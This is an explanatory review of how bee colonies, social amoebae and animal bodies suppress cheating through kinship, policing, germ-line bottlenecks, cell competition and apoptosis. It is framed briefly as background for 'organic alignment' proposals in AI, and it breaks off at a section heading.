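# Conflict Suppression in Biological Superorganisms and Proposals for Organic AI Alignment

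## What is a superorganism, and why is it compared with AI?

A superorganism is a group of organisms so closely integrated that the group functions as one organism. The usual example is a honeybee colony, in which tens of thousands of workers gather food, build comb and rear young while a single queen lays nearly all the eggs. Biologists compare such colonies with animal bodies, where most cells maintain the body and only a few leave descendants in the next generation. In both cases, the members could sometimes gain by reproducing themselves, but something usually stops them. Some AI researchers now use bodies and colonies as a model for how AI systems and people might come to share goals.

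### Honeybee workers that lay eggs

A worker honeybee cannot mate, but she has working ovaries and can produce sons, because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used an enzyme marker to trace the mothers of about 1,950 newly laid male eggs from four colonies, and estimated that workers lay around 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen. The estimate is rough, because only twelve of the eggs could not have been the queen's, and anything from 4% to 14% would fit the data. Even so, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers remove nearly all the worker-laid eggs before they hatch.

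Few workers lay eggs. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers without finding one that carried a full-sized egg, and calculated that fewer than one in ten thousand could account for all the eggs workers lay.

A *part* is a lower-level member of a whole, such as a worker in a colony or a cell in a body. A *cheater* is a part that gains reproduction or resources at the expense of the whole. The word does not imply intention, and it fits a laying worker only to the extent that her laying harms the colony, which nobody had measured when Visscher wrote. *Conflict suppression* is any arrangement that removes the opportunity to cheat or the gain from cheating. When the parts themselves stop or cancel one another's cheating, as the egg-removing workers do, biologists call it *policing*. Bodies also suppress conflict in other ways, including *apoptosis*, the orderly self-destruction of a cell.

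A honeybee colony is also *eusocial*, meaning that its members care for the young together, only some of them reproduce, and adult generations overlap. The entomologist E. O. Wilson made this definition standard in 1971. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, object that it is too broad because it includes small colonies whose helpers may still become breeders. They would reserve the word superorganism for colonies in which queens and workers differ physically and the workers never mate, which includes honeybee colonies.

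### Wheeler's ant colony

The philosopher Herbert Spencer used "superorganism" for human societies in the nineteenth century. The comparison between an insect colony and a body owes more to the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who argued in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) that the colony is "a true organism" and not merely analogous to one. Biologists divide an animal's body into the *germ line*, the cells that give rise to the next generation, and the *soma*, the rest of the body. Wheeler counted the queen and the young winged males and females as the colony's germ line, and the workers and soldiers as its soma.

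On this reading the founding queen corresponds to a fertilised egg, because she gives rise to both workers and reproductives. As further evidence, Wheeler noted that if an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a well-fed queen will rear new ones, much as some animals regrow lost tissue. He also likened colony founding to budding when a young queen leaves an overgrown nest with a band of workers to start a daughter colony.

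Some of the parallels are loose (Wheeler also likened the colony to a giant single-celled sea creature with the nest as its shell). But his observation that no individual directs the colony has lasted. The queen lays eggs but does not govern. Wheeler admitted that this left open what coordinates the workers, and he did not explain in the lecture how natural selection could have produced animals that spend their lives raising another's young.

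### Hamilton's rule

An organism's *fitness* is its success in leaving offspring, and natural selection spreads inherited traits that increase it. A worker that leaves no offspring seems to have no fitness. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such workers could evolve. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the offspring of those who receive the help. *Inclusive fitness* therefore counts an individual's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own.

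How much a relative counts depends on *relatedness*, written *r*, which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings in most animals, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0 between strangers. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a helpful act when

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains and *c* the number the helper loses. Suppose an animal gives up two offspring and its sibling raises five more as a result. With a full sibling, *rb* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds the cost of 2, and the helping spreads. With a half-sibling it is only 1.25, and the same act dies out.

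Field biologists can seldom measure all three quantities. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) came close in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*. Over 19 years and 2,230 litters of Canadian red squirrels, they recorded five females that adopted an orphan, each time a relative's. They took *c* to be the drop in survival of the female's own young in a larger litter, and *rb* − *c* was positive in all five cases. Two other females, which already had three young each, had orphaned kin nearby but did not adopt, and for them *rb* − *c* was negative. The rule predicts this pattern, but five adoptions are few, and in two of them *rb* − *c* was only 0.0002, so a slightly different survival estimate would have made it negative.

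*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) avoided the measurement problem by simulating the animals. Simulated robots in groups of eight pushed food items to a wall. Each robot inherited the settings of a small neural network that determined whether it kept the reward or gave it to the other seven. The experimenters set relatedness, cost and benefit themselves, and tested 25 combinations, each in 20 separate populations over 500 generations of selection. Sharing spread when *r* was above *c*/*b* and stayed rare when it was below.

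The benefits in that experiment added up, but in nature they often don't, and the rule is contentious in those cases. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) argues that if *b* and *c* are measured against what would have happened had the animal acted otherwise, the rule can fail, depending on how the payoffs combine and how the population is structured. A more abstract version defines *b* and *c* statistically and holds for every case of natural selection, even where *r* is zero. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) notes that biologists can reasonably dispute how much this version explains, because it is so general. The simple version is enough for the basic logic of why kin help kin.

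Relatedness also shows why the bees are in conflict. A worker passes half her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. She got only half her genes from her mother, and a brother carries half of their mother's genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.25. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) starts from these figures. If the colony is going to rear one more male, he will carry more of a worker's genes if he is her son than if he is the queen's.

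Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines a *potential* conflict as one that exists whenever members of a group would maximise their inclusive fitness in different ways. It becomes *actual* only if it shows in their behaviour, which sometimes never happens. For example, a honeybee queen mates with many males, so her daughters include both full and half-sisters. A worker would gain by raising her full sisters as the next queens, but workers cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters well enough to do this.

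### Selection within and between groups

The same logic can also be stated in terms of groups instead of relatives. Suppose one group of ten animals has eight cooperators and two cheaters, while another has two cooperators and eight cheaters. Each animal would have one offspring on its own. A cooperator gives up that offspring to add five to its group's output, and all ten members, including the cheaters, share those five equally.

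| Group | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per cheater | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperators | 4 | 5 | 80% | 76% |
| Mostly cheaters | 1 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| Both together | 3.4 | 2.6 | 50% | 57% |

Selection within each group favors cheaters, because they take the shared benefit without contributing to it. Cooperators still become more common overall through selection between groups, since the cooperative group produces 42 offspring and the other only 18. If the same two groups continued, cheaters would come to dominate both. Cooperation lasts only if new groups keep forming in a way that puts cooperators together again, for example by founding each group from close relatives.

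Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators, and the average cheater lives in one that is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups, counting each animal as a member of its own group. Multiplying this by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1.

In 1989 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed that a group becomes an organism when selection between groups overwhelms selection within them. Ratnieks and the biologist Kern Reeve soon asked how strong selection between groups must be to count as overwhelming, given that even honeybees have conflicts of interest over which larvae to raise as queens. *Design for an Individual* (2022) describes another difficulty, drawn from earlier work by philosophers of biology. An observer can draw a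 boundary around any collection of animals and calculate figures like those in the table, so a difference in output between groups does not by itself make a group an individual.

### The major transitions

Separate biological units have combined into larger wholes several times in evolution. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex cells with nuclei, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. The biologist Leo Buss analysed this kind of change in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Such changes are usually called major transitions, after John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which also included the origins of sex and human language.

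*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) covers only transitions that produced a new kind of individual, and sets two conditions for them. First, parts that could once reproduce independently can now do so only within the larger unit. Second, the unit has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as one individual with a single interest. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites meet both conditions. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on their colonies but have too much conflict. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without the helpers. Human societies meet neither condition.

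Honeybee colonies qualify as superorganisms even though their workers still lay eggs and destroy one another's. Visscher interpreted the same behaviour as direct and continuing conflict. The two judgements are compatible if the test is how much cheating succeeds, since only one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. A superorganism can therefore contain parts with their own interests, as long as they gain almost nothing by acting on them.

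Transitions also differ in the kinds of parts that join together. The evolutionary biologist David Queller distinguished *fraternal* transitions, in which the parts are related and similar, from *egalitarian* ones, in which they are unrelated and different. Bodies and insect colonies are fraternal. In each generation, an animal passes through a *bottleneck*, a stage at which the whole organism consists of one or very few cells. All its later cells descend from a single fertilised egg, so their relatedness is 1, apart from new mutations. A skin cell that leaves no descendants loses nothing in inclusive fitness, because the egg or sperm cells carry the same genes.

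The complex cell had an egalitarian origin. One microbe took in another of a different kind, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy. Neither partner could pass on its genes by helping the other's offspring instead of its own, so both lineages had to keep reproducing, and something else had to hold the partnership together. Partners of different kinds have different abilities from the start. West and colleagues point out that members of one species usually form a group first and divide the labour later, whereas partners from different species can already be specialised when they join.

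### AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people intend and would endorse. Developers mostly attempt it by choosing rules or objectives and training a system to follow them.

Some researchers want AI systems and humans to align the way the cells of a body do. *Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the AI research company Softmax, defines *organic alignment* as a process in which interdependent individuals adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal while keeping different roles. It contrasts this with *hierarchical alignment*, which relies on control from above.

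## Does kinship or policing keep the parts cooperating?

Kinship makes the parts of a group cheat less, but some cheating still benefits the cheaters unless the parts are genetically identical. Policing can suppress the remaining cheating, though it reduces the fitness of the parts that do it. Frank (1995) combined kinship and policing in a short model in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*.

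### Frank's model of mutual policing

Each member of a group has a level of selfishness, *z*, between 0 and 1, and the average for its group is *Z*. Selfish members take a larger share of what the group produces, but the group produces less as its members become more selfish. A member's fitness is its share of the output multiplied by that output:

*w* = (*z*/*Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

Suppose a mutation makes its carriers more selfish by a small amount *d*. Relatives tend to carry it too, so the group's average rises by *rd*, where *r* is relatedness, counting each member as part of its own group. This affects a carrier in two ways:

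- Its share grows by (1 − *r*)*d*/*Z*, because its own selfishness has risen by *d* and the average by only *rd*. With an output of 1 − *Z*, that is worth (1 − *r*)(1 − *Z*)*d*/*Z* in fitness.
- The group's output falls by *rd*.

Selfishness stops rising when the gain equals the loss, or when (1 − *r*)(1 − *Z*) = *rZ*, which simplifies to *Z* = 1 − *r*. Clones (*r* = 1) therefore evolve no selfishness, while a group with a relatedness of 0.25 settles at *Z* = 0.75 and produces a quarter of what it could.

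Frank then let each member invest an amount *a* in policing, with a group average of *A*. Policing shares out a fraction *A* of the output equally and prevents the same fraction of the damage from selfishness. The member doing it pays a cost *c* per unit. In slightly simplified notation, fitness becomes

*w* = [*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

In a group with no policing, selfishness is 1 − *r* and output is *r*. A new mutation makes its carriers invest a small amount *d* in policing. A carrier's share falls by *cd*, which lowers its fitness by *crd* because output is *r*. Average policing rises by *rd*, which raises output by *r*(1 − *r*)*d*. Policing spreads if *r*(1 − *r*) is greater than *cr*, which simplifies to *r* < 1 − *c*.

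With *r* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.1, the condition holds easily, since 0.25 is below 0.9. The gain is 0.1875*d* and the cost only 0.025*d*. Policing continues to increase until it is complete. Every member then pays 0.1, the group produces its maximum of 1, and fitness is 0.9 instead of 0.25. The equation gives these outcomes for other levels of relatedness, with the cost still at 0.1:

| Relatedness | Selfishness without policing | Fitness without policing | Policing that evolves | Final fitness |
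|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 (complete) | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (complete) | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |

Policing evolves where kinship leaves conflict unresolved, because there is still damage to prevent. At a relatedness of 0.95, selfishness wastes only 5% of the output, while complete policing would use up 10%. But policing also needs some kinship to start. At a relatedness of zero, its benefits go to members that are no more likely than anyone else to carry the policing mutation.

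Policing in this model does not make members less selfish. In the worked example, selfishness rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1 once policing passes about a third of its full level, because a more productive group has more to compete for. The model also assumes that cheaters lose nothing when they fail. Insects seem to behave differently. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) notes that fewer workers activate their ovaries in species where policing is more effective.

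Ågren and colleagues also mention the criticism that the assumptions of Frank's model make policing particularly likely to evolve. One is that policing uses up part of a member's share of the group's output, so a member loses little fitness by policing when the group is producing little. If policing instead reduced fitness by a fixed amount *c*, it would spread only when *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*, where *r* is relatedness. With *c* = 0.1, relatedness would have to be between about 0.11 and 0.89. Frank also assumed that policing can recover everything the group loses to selfishness, and without that assumption complete policing does not evolve.

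### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists can legitimately describe a group the same way. They started from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which adds selection between groups to the average selection within them.

They then looked for six mathematical links between this equation and a group that maximises its own reproduction. One link is that if every group is already doing as well as it can, no new mutation should be able to spread. All six hold for groups of clones. Four hold for groups of non-clones that completely repress internal competition, meaning that every member has the same expected reproductive success. Some members may still end up sterile, as long as all had equal prospects. None of the links holds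 if group members differ genetically and can compete.

The two links that fail under repression concern improvements to how the group is organised. If an improvement needs several members with the right genes, rare mutants scattered across different groups will not produce it. In a clonal group, one mutant founder is enough, because all the members inherit its genes.

Gardner and Grafen argue that a group cannot have evolved policing for its own good, because it only becomes an adapted unit once something has already suppressed the conflict inside it. They argue that policing has to be explained by the inclusive fitness of the individuals that do it. They also reject sterile workers as the mark of a superorganism, since a clonal group can be a superorganism without them and sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over the colony's sex ratio.

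*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the analysis to colonies with one queen and fully sterile workers. All six links hold in these colonies, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. But if the workers' genes help determine this, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen, because only she can pass those genes on.

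Few insects meet this standard. According to Twyman and Gardner, a single queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants, and all six links fail once workers lay eggs or several queens share a nest. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species will meet the standard perfectly, but think the idea is still useful where selection within the group is negligible. Honeybees fail the strict test, yet Gardner and Grafen count them among the obvious candidates because so little cheating succeeds in their colonies. This looser standard makes being a superorganism a matter of degree, unlike the formal result.

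### Amoebae that evolved among strangers

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the rest as spores. A strain cheats if it contributes more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk.

*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published in 2011. They founded 24 lines from one laboratory strain and put each through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, about 290 generations. At the start of each round they mixed the spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on a new plate, so that a mutant would mostly meet cells without its mutation. By the end, 19 of the 24 lines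 cheated their ancestor. On average 31% of the cells in a line, and in one case 69%, had lost the ability to form a fruiting body on their own. These strains could make spores only by exploiting others, and spore production fell quickly as they became more common.

The same research group also ran 90 lines, moving a single randomly chosen amoeba to a new plate each time. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* reports that after almost a thousand generations, none of the 90 had lost the ability to fruit. The researchers used this result to estimate the highest plausible rate at which such mutations arise, and calculated that a colony growing from one cell could reach the size of a blue whale before cheaters with these mutations became a problem.

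The 90 lines never formed fruiting bodies during the experiment, so it measured how often cheating mutations appear, not whether high relatedness stops them from spreading. A later study, *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity*, tested this more directly by manipulating how clones grew and dispersed. Cheating mutants spread when relatedness was low but not when it was high.

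Walker and colleagues also checked whether the non-fruiting mutants in the original experiment were simply better at feeding. In lines that had evolved without ever reaching the multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants barely increased. Their advantage must therefore arise while the cells are together, and cheating is the most likely explanation.

Wild amoebae live mostly among kin. Strassmann and Queller report in *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae* that 77% of 88 wild fruiting bodies were clonal and that relatedness within them averaged more than 0.86. Their group had also found that none of more than 2,000 wild clones depended on cheating. Still, some conflict seems to remain. In *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum*, lines that evolved with no opportunity to cheat or be cheated became worse at competing in mixed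 groups, which suggests that selection in the wild maintains that ability.

### Clonal bodies and monogamous queens

In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) looked for the same effect across the history of life. They compared 149 species whose cells stay with their parent cell, forming clonal groups, with 19 whose groups form when separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular (able to complete their life cycle only as a multicellular organism), while none of the five other lineages had.

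Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups had roughly 100 times as many cells, but the difference was not statistically significant because sizes varied so much and multicellularity has evolved so few times.

The comparison includes only five non-clonal lineages, and clonal groups differ from them in more than relatedness. Nearly all clonal groups pass through a single-cell stage, after which the cells share a developmental history that could make it easier to coordinate different roles. Fisher and colleagues reply that this would explain how cells specialise but not why selection favours specialisation. The amoeba experiments help isolate the effect of relatedness because they changed it within one species.

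Sexual animals can't produce clonal families, but lifelong monogamy has nearly the same effect. A young insect that stays to help its mother gives up offspring of its own for extra siblings, so both sides of Hamilton's rule are weighted by relatedness. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, pointed out that if the mother mates with one male for life, the helper's average relatedness is 0.5 to both its siblings and its own offspring. Relatedness then cancels out, and helping spreads if it produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring the helper gives up. If the mother mates with many males, relatedness to siblings falls towards 0.25, and helping has to produce about twice as many siblings as the offspring given up.

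Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues tested this in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008) by reconstructing the mating habits of ancestral bees, wasps and ants from data on 267 living species. In all eight independent eusocial lineages they examined, the ancestral females mated with a single male. Mating with several males always evolved later.

Honeybee queens now mate with many males, so a colony evidently does not need high relatedness to stay together once it exists. Twyman and Gardner can explain this. Once workers have lost the ability to reproduce, any relatedness above zero is enough for selection to favour what is good for the colony. That includes extra matings, if they give the queen more sperm and so a larger workforce. Honeybee workers can still lay eggs, so policing has to compensate for some of the lost relatedness.

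### The dispute over kin selection

The best-known attack on this approach, *Evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), argues that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, that ordinary population genetics explains eusociality without it, and that close kinship in insect colonies is more a consequence of eusociality than a cause. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that Hamilton's theory was like an "ancient epicycle", one of the extra circles that astronomers once needed to make their model of the solar system fit their observations.

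Part of their case was historical. Biologists had thought that so many ants, bees and wasps are eusocial because full sisters in these groups are unusually closely related. By the 1990s that explanation was failing, partly because termites, which have ordinary inheritance, are also eusocial. But it was only one application of kin selection. Boomsma's argument about monogamy does not depend on that explanation, and it covers termites as well.

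In 2011 *Nature* published several replies, including one with 137 signatories, who argued that inclusive fitness is as general as the theory of natural selection and has made many successful predictions. Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011) responded with the evidence on ancestral monogamy in *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*.

In 2015, Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller re-examined the kind of model that Nowak and colleagues had used and found that it assumed high relatedness throughout, so it could not show that relatedness was unimportant. When they allowed relatedness to vary, it had a large effect on whether eusociality evolved. The original model also assumed that the queen's genes controlled what workers did. If workers' own genes influence what they do, conflict with the queen becomes possible.

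Wilson had already objected in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the monogamy study left out many lineages that never became eusocial, and that there are other explanations for why queens later began mating with several males. The first objection has some force, because if most solitary bees and wasps also mated once, finding monogamy in all eight ancestors would be less surprising. It does not undermine the amoeba experiments or the comparison of multicellular lineages. The mathematical dispute over whether inclusive fitness is the best method of calculation is harder to settle, but relatedness affects the result whichever method biologists use.

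### The case for enforcement

Ågren and colleagues think biologists have paid too much attention to kinship, which cannot keep unrelated partners cooperating. They define enforcement as any action that evolved at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour among cooperating partners, and find examples at every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species.

Some of the clearest cases are inside genomes. The P element is a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome of fruit flies and can damage the flies' offspring. Researchers first detected it in the 1970s, and American fly populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. There are examples in vertebrates too. Among superb fairy-wrens, young birds help a breeding pair raise its chicks, and breeding males punished helpers that experimenters had prevented from helping.

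Effective enforcement is easy to miss because it leaves little cheating to see. Often researchers can detect it only by making a part cheat, as with the fairy-wrens, or by crossing two populations so that the offspring inherit a selfish gene without the genes that suppress it.

Ågren and colleagues also modeled systems ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. In all of them, selfishness damaged cooperation, and enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions unless it reduced the enforcers' fitness too much. In one model, molecules sharing a cell had too little common interest to evolve much self-restraint, but enough to evolve enforcement, which then produced high levels of cooperation. Frank's model behaves similarly at a relatedness of 0.25.

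This is good evidence that enforcement is widespread, but weaker evidence that it matters more than kinship. The definition of enforcement is broad enough to include choosing cooperative partners and even a damaged cell's self-destruction. The survey also covers only systems where somebody has looked for enforcement, a limit it acknowledges. It also accepts that the two explanations overlap, since a cell's self-destruction for the good of the body can evolve only through kin selection.

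### Who pays for policing?

Policing creates a new opportunity to cheat. A member can refrain from stealing but leave the policing to others, which is called *second-order free riding*. In the worked example from Frank's model, a member of a large, fully policed group has a fitness of 0.9. If it alone stopped policing, its fitness would rise to 1, because policing reduces its fitness by 0.1.

Gardner and West note in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans* that punishing often leaves the punisher worse off, so it is not obvious how it could evolve. In insects, punishers may also reproduce less. Narraway (2010) notes in *The hidden cost of altruistic policing* that workers who police are less likely to lay eggs themselves.

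Frank argues that kinship keeps the parts cooperating. A mutation that makes its carrier stop policing also makes the carrier's relatives stop, so the group's output falls. If policing lowers an individual's fitness by 0.1, complete policing is stable when relatedness is above about 0.11. Below that, individuals benefit from some free riding.

It also helps if policing uses few resources, or if one partner is much more powerful than the others and keeps most of the benefit. Some safeguards work without any individuals acting as police. *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (Frank, 2003) gives the example of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in which each chromosome normally has an equal chance of being passed on. A chromosome can then leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring.

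Workers can also police each other for selfish reasons. A worker that eats her rivals' eggs makes room for her own, and Ågren and colleagues suggest that some worker policing is a by-product of this competition. Tree wasps seem to be an example, because some of the workers that destroy other workers' eggs also lay their own.

Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson modelled this strategy in 2008, calling the individuals that use it "selfish punishers". These individuals cheat but also punish other cheaters, and what they gain by cheating helps make up for what they lose by punishing. In the model, this limits selfishness and lets honest cooperators survive alongside the selfish punishers, but cheating never disappears completely.

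## How does a body keep its cells in line?

A human body grows from one fertilised egg into tens of trillions of almost genetically identical cells. Clones evolve no selfishness in Frank's model, but kinship alone is not enough to keep a body's cells cooperating, because they mutate as they divide. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster or live longer leaves more copies of itself inside the body, even if it eventually kills the body. Bodies therefore have other safeguards, which begin to act at different stages between the egg and old age.

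### What a cell can cheat on

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on, called the foundations of multicellularity. The paper defines a cheating cell as one that breaks a rule other cells follow and gains by it, whether or not it evolved to do so.

| Foundation | What cells normally do | How a cell can cheat |
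|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Division of labour | Mature into a specialised type, such as a muscle cell | Stay immature and do no specialised work |
| Sharing of resources | Use a limited share of oxygen and nutrients | Use more, or cause new blood vessels to grow towards it |
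| Care of the surroundings | Maintain the supporting material between cells and clear away waste | Break down the supporting material |

Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, added a sixth foundation, staying close together, because the original list had no category that fit cancers that spread to other organs. Cells that stay together after dividing have close relatives as neighbours, which favours cooperation, but they can't move away from a neighbour that cheats. Maley and colleagues think this probably led bodies to evolve ways of detecting and removing cheaters where they are, including the immune system.

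Much of the cooperation among a body's cells builds on abilities that evolved in single-celled organisms. Single cells can stop dividing when conditions are poor, and some can destroy themselves. In bodies, cells came to do these things in response to signals from other cells. Because the same genes may still help a cell survive, a mutation that disrupts cooperation can also harm the cell that carries it. For example, cancer cells often keep dividing when nutrients run short, whereas healthy cells pause and avoid damage.

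### One cell at the start

The fertilised egg is a bottleneck that makes it harder for cheating mutations to spread. If new bodies instead grew from clumps of a hundred cells, and one cell in a clump had such a mutation, its descendants could multiply at the expense of the other ninety-nine lineages and make up more of the next clump. The laboratory amoebae that evolved among strangers had no bottleneck, and most of those lines evolved to cheat.

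In a body that grows from one egg, a mutation already in the egg is in every cell, so the mutant cells have no cooperators to exploit. The body is likely to leave fewer offspring than other bodies, and selection between bodies then removes the mutation.

Most animals set aside the ancestors of their eggs and sperm early in embryonic life, as Fentress and De Tomaso (2023) note in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*. A mutation that arises later in a skin or liver cell therefore has almost no chance of reaching the next generation, however many copies of itself the cell makes.

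Separating the germ line stops cheating from building up over generations, but it cannot prevent cheating within one lifetime. Natural selection has no foresight, so a mutant lineage can keep growing for as long as the body lives.

### Competition between embryonic cells

Starting about six days after fertilisation, the cells that will form a mouse's body multiply about 100-fold in 36 hours. Up to 35% of them die during this period. Some are badly damaged. Others could have survived but die because their neighbours are fitter, a process biologists call *cell competition*.

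Ginés Morata and Pedro Ripoll discovered cell competition in 1975 while studying fruit flies with mutations in *Minute* genes that slow protein production. *Proteostatic defect drives biophysical remodeling that triggers cell competition* describes how *Minute* cells die when normal cells surround them, but if all the cells have the mutation, they survive and the embryo develops into an adult fly. A cell's survival therefore depends on how it compares with its neighbours.

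*Winners take it all* (Fantová, Warmuzová and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the comparison can happen. Fast-growing cells can kill their neighbours by squeezing them. Cells can also compete for chemical signals they need to survive. In the developing fly wing, cells with low levels of the growth-promoting protein Myc receive too little of one such signal and destroy themselves. In other cases, molecules on a cell's surface mark it as less fit, or bind to receptors on a weaker neighbour and trigger its death.

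Cell competition does not always favour the cells that are safest for the body. In *Mosaic gastruloids reveal a temporal restriction for developmental cell competition*, Frenster, Babin and colleagues (2026) grew small clumps of mouse stem cells that develop somewhat like an early embryo. They mixed 150 normal cells with 25 that lacked p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. After five days, the clumps consisted mostly of mutant cells. Even two mutant cells at the start measurably reduced the growth of 150 normal ones.

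The normal cells kept dividing at nearly the usual rate, but their p53 levels rose and more of them destroyed themselves. So the working safeguard killed healthy cells, while the mutants that lacked it survived. The danger seems brief, because the effect occurred only while both kinds of cell were in a short stage around the start of body formation. These clumps are also simpler than real embryos.

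### Limits on division

Aktipis and colleagues note that adult bodies strictly suppress cells' capacity to divide, except in stem cells, their immediate descendants and a few tissues such as the liver. This is true even in the skin and gut, which constantly replace their cells. A mature skin cell that acquires a dangerous mutation usually dies or wears away before it can do much harm.

Normal cells also stop dividing when other cells press against them on all sides, which biologists call *contact inhibition*. A cell that is less sensitive to crowding can keep dividing when its neighbours stop. *Physical traits of supercompetitors in cell competition* therefore includes contact inhibition among the factors that determine which cells win when they compete by squeezing one another.

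Most cells also need a steady supply of survival signals from their surroundings. This helps keep them in place, because a cell that comes loose from its tissue loses the signals it needs. In the thymus, an organ in the chest where some immune cells mature, young cells compete for a signal called interleukin-7, and older cells that respond to it less well die.

The body also limits how many times most cells can divide. Chromosomes have protective caps at their ends called *telomeres*, which shorten at each division because the cell cannot fully copy the ends of its DNA. The enzyme telomerase can lengthen them again, but most human body cells make very little of it. When the telomeres become too short, the cell treats the exposed chromosome ends as damaged DNA and permanently stops dividing, a state called *senescence*.

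This response depends partly on p53. *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner, Venkatachalam et al., 2002) reviews earlier experiments in which human cells lacking working p53 took longer to become senescent. Mice without telomerase eventually had short telomeres, high p53 activity and shorter lives, and removing p53 reversed some of their early ageing.

### How a damaged cell destroys itself

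The same protein also responds to DNA damage, and can lead to apoptosis. Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer*, describe how it does so, and the last steps are standard cell biology:

1. In a healthy cell, a protein called MDM2 marks p53 for destruction, so the cell contains very little of it.
2. DNA damage interferes with this, and p53 accumulates. When Tyner and colleagues gave mice a dose of radiation, p53 in their kidneys rose sharply within four hours. An overactive growth gene can have the same effect through another protein, ARF, which inhibits MDM2.
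3. p53 switches on other genes. One of them, *p21*, stops the cell from dividing, either temporarily while it repairs its DNA or permanently. Another, *PUMA*, starts apoptosis.
4. PUMA causes the mitochondria to leak proteins into the rest of the cell. These activate enzymes called caspases, which cut up the cell's contents.
5. The cell breaks into small membrane-wrapped pieces, and other cells engulf them. In the experiment by Frenster and colleagues, about 70% of the cells of one colour contained material from neighbours of the other colour.

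Whether a damaged cell repairs itself, stops dividing or dies depends on how severe the damage is and what kind of cell it is, in ways that biologists only partly understand. But the p53 gene is clearly important. According to *p53 as an intervention target for cancer and aging*, most mice without it develop cancer at about six months of age. More than half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene.

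Kin selection can favour a cell's self-destruction, called apoptosis, because the body's egg or sperm cells carry the same genes. But this safeguard can fail because it relies on the damaged cell to carry it out. A cell with a mutated p53 gene may no longer respond to damage at all, and other cells then have to stop it.

### Removal by neighbours and immune cells

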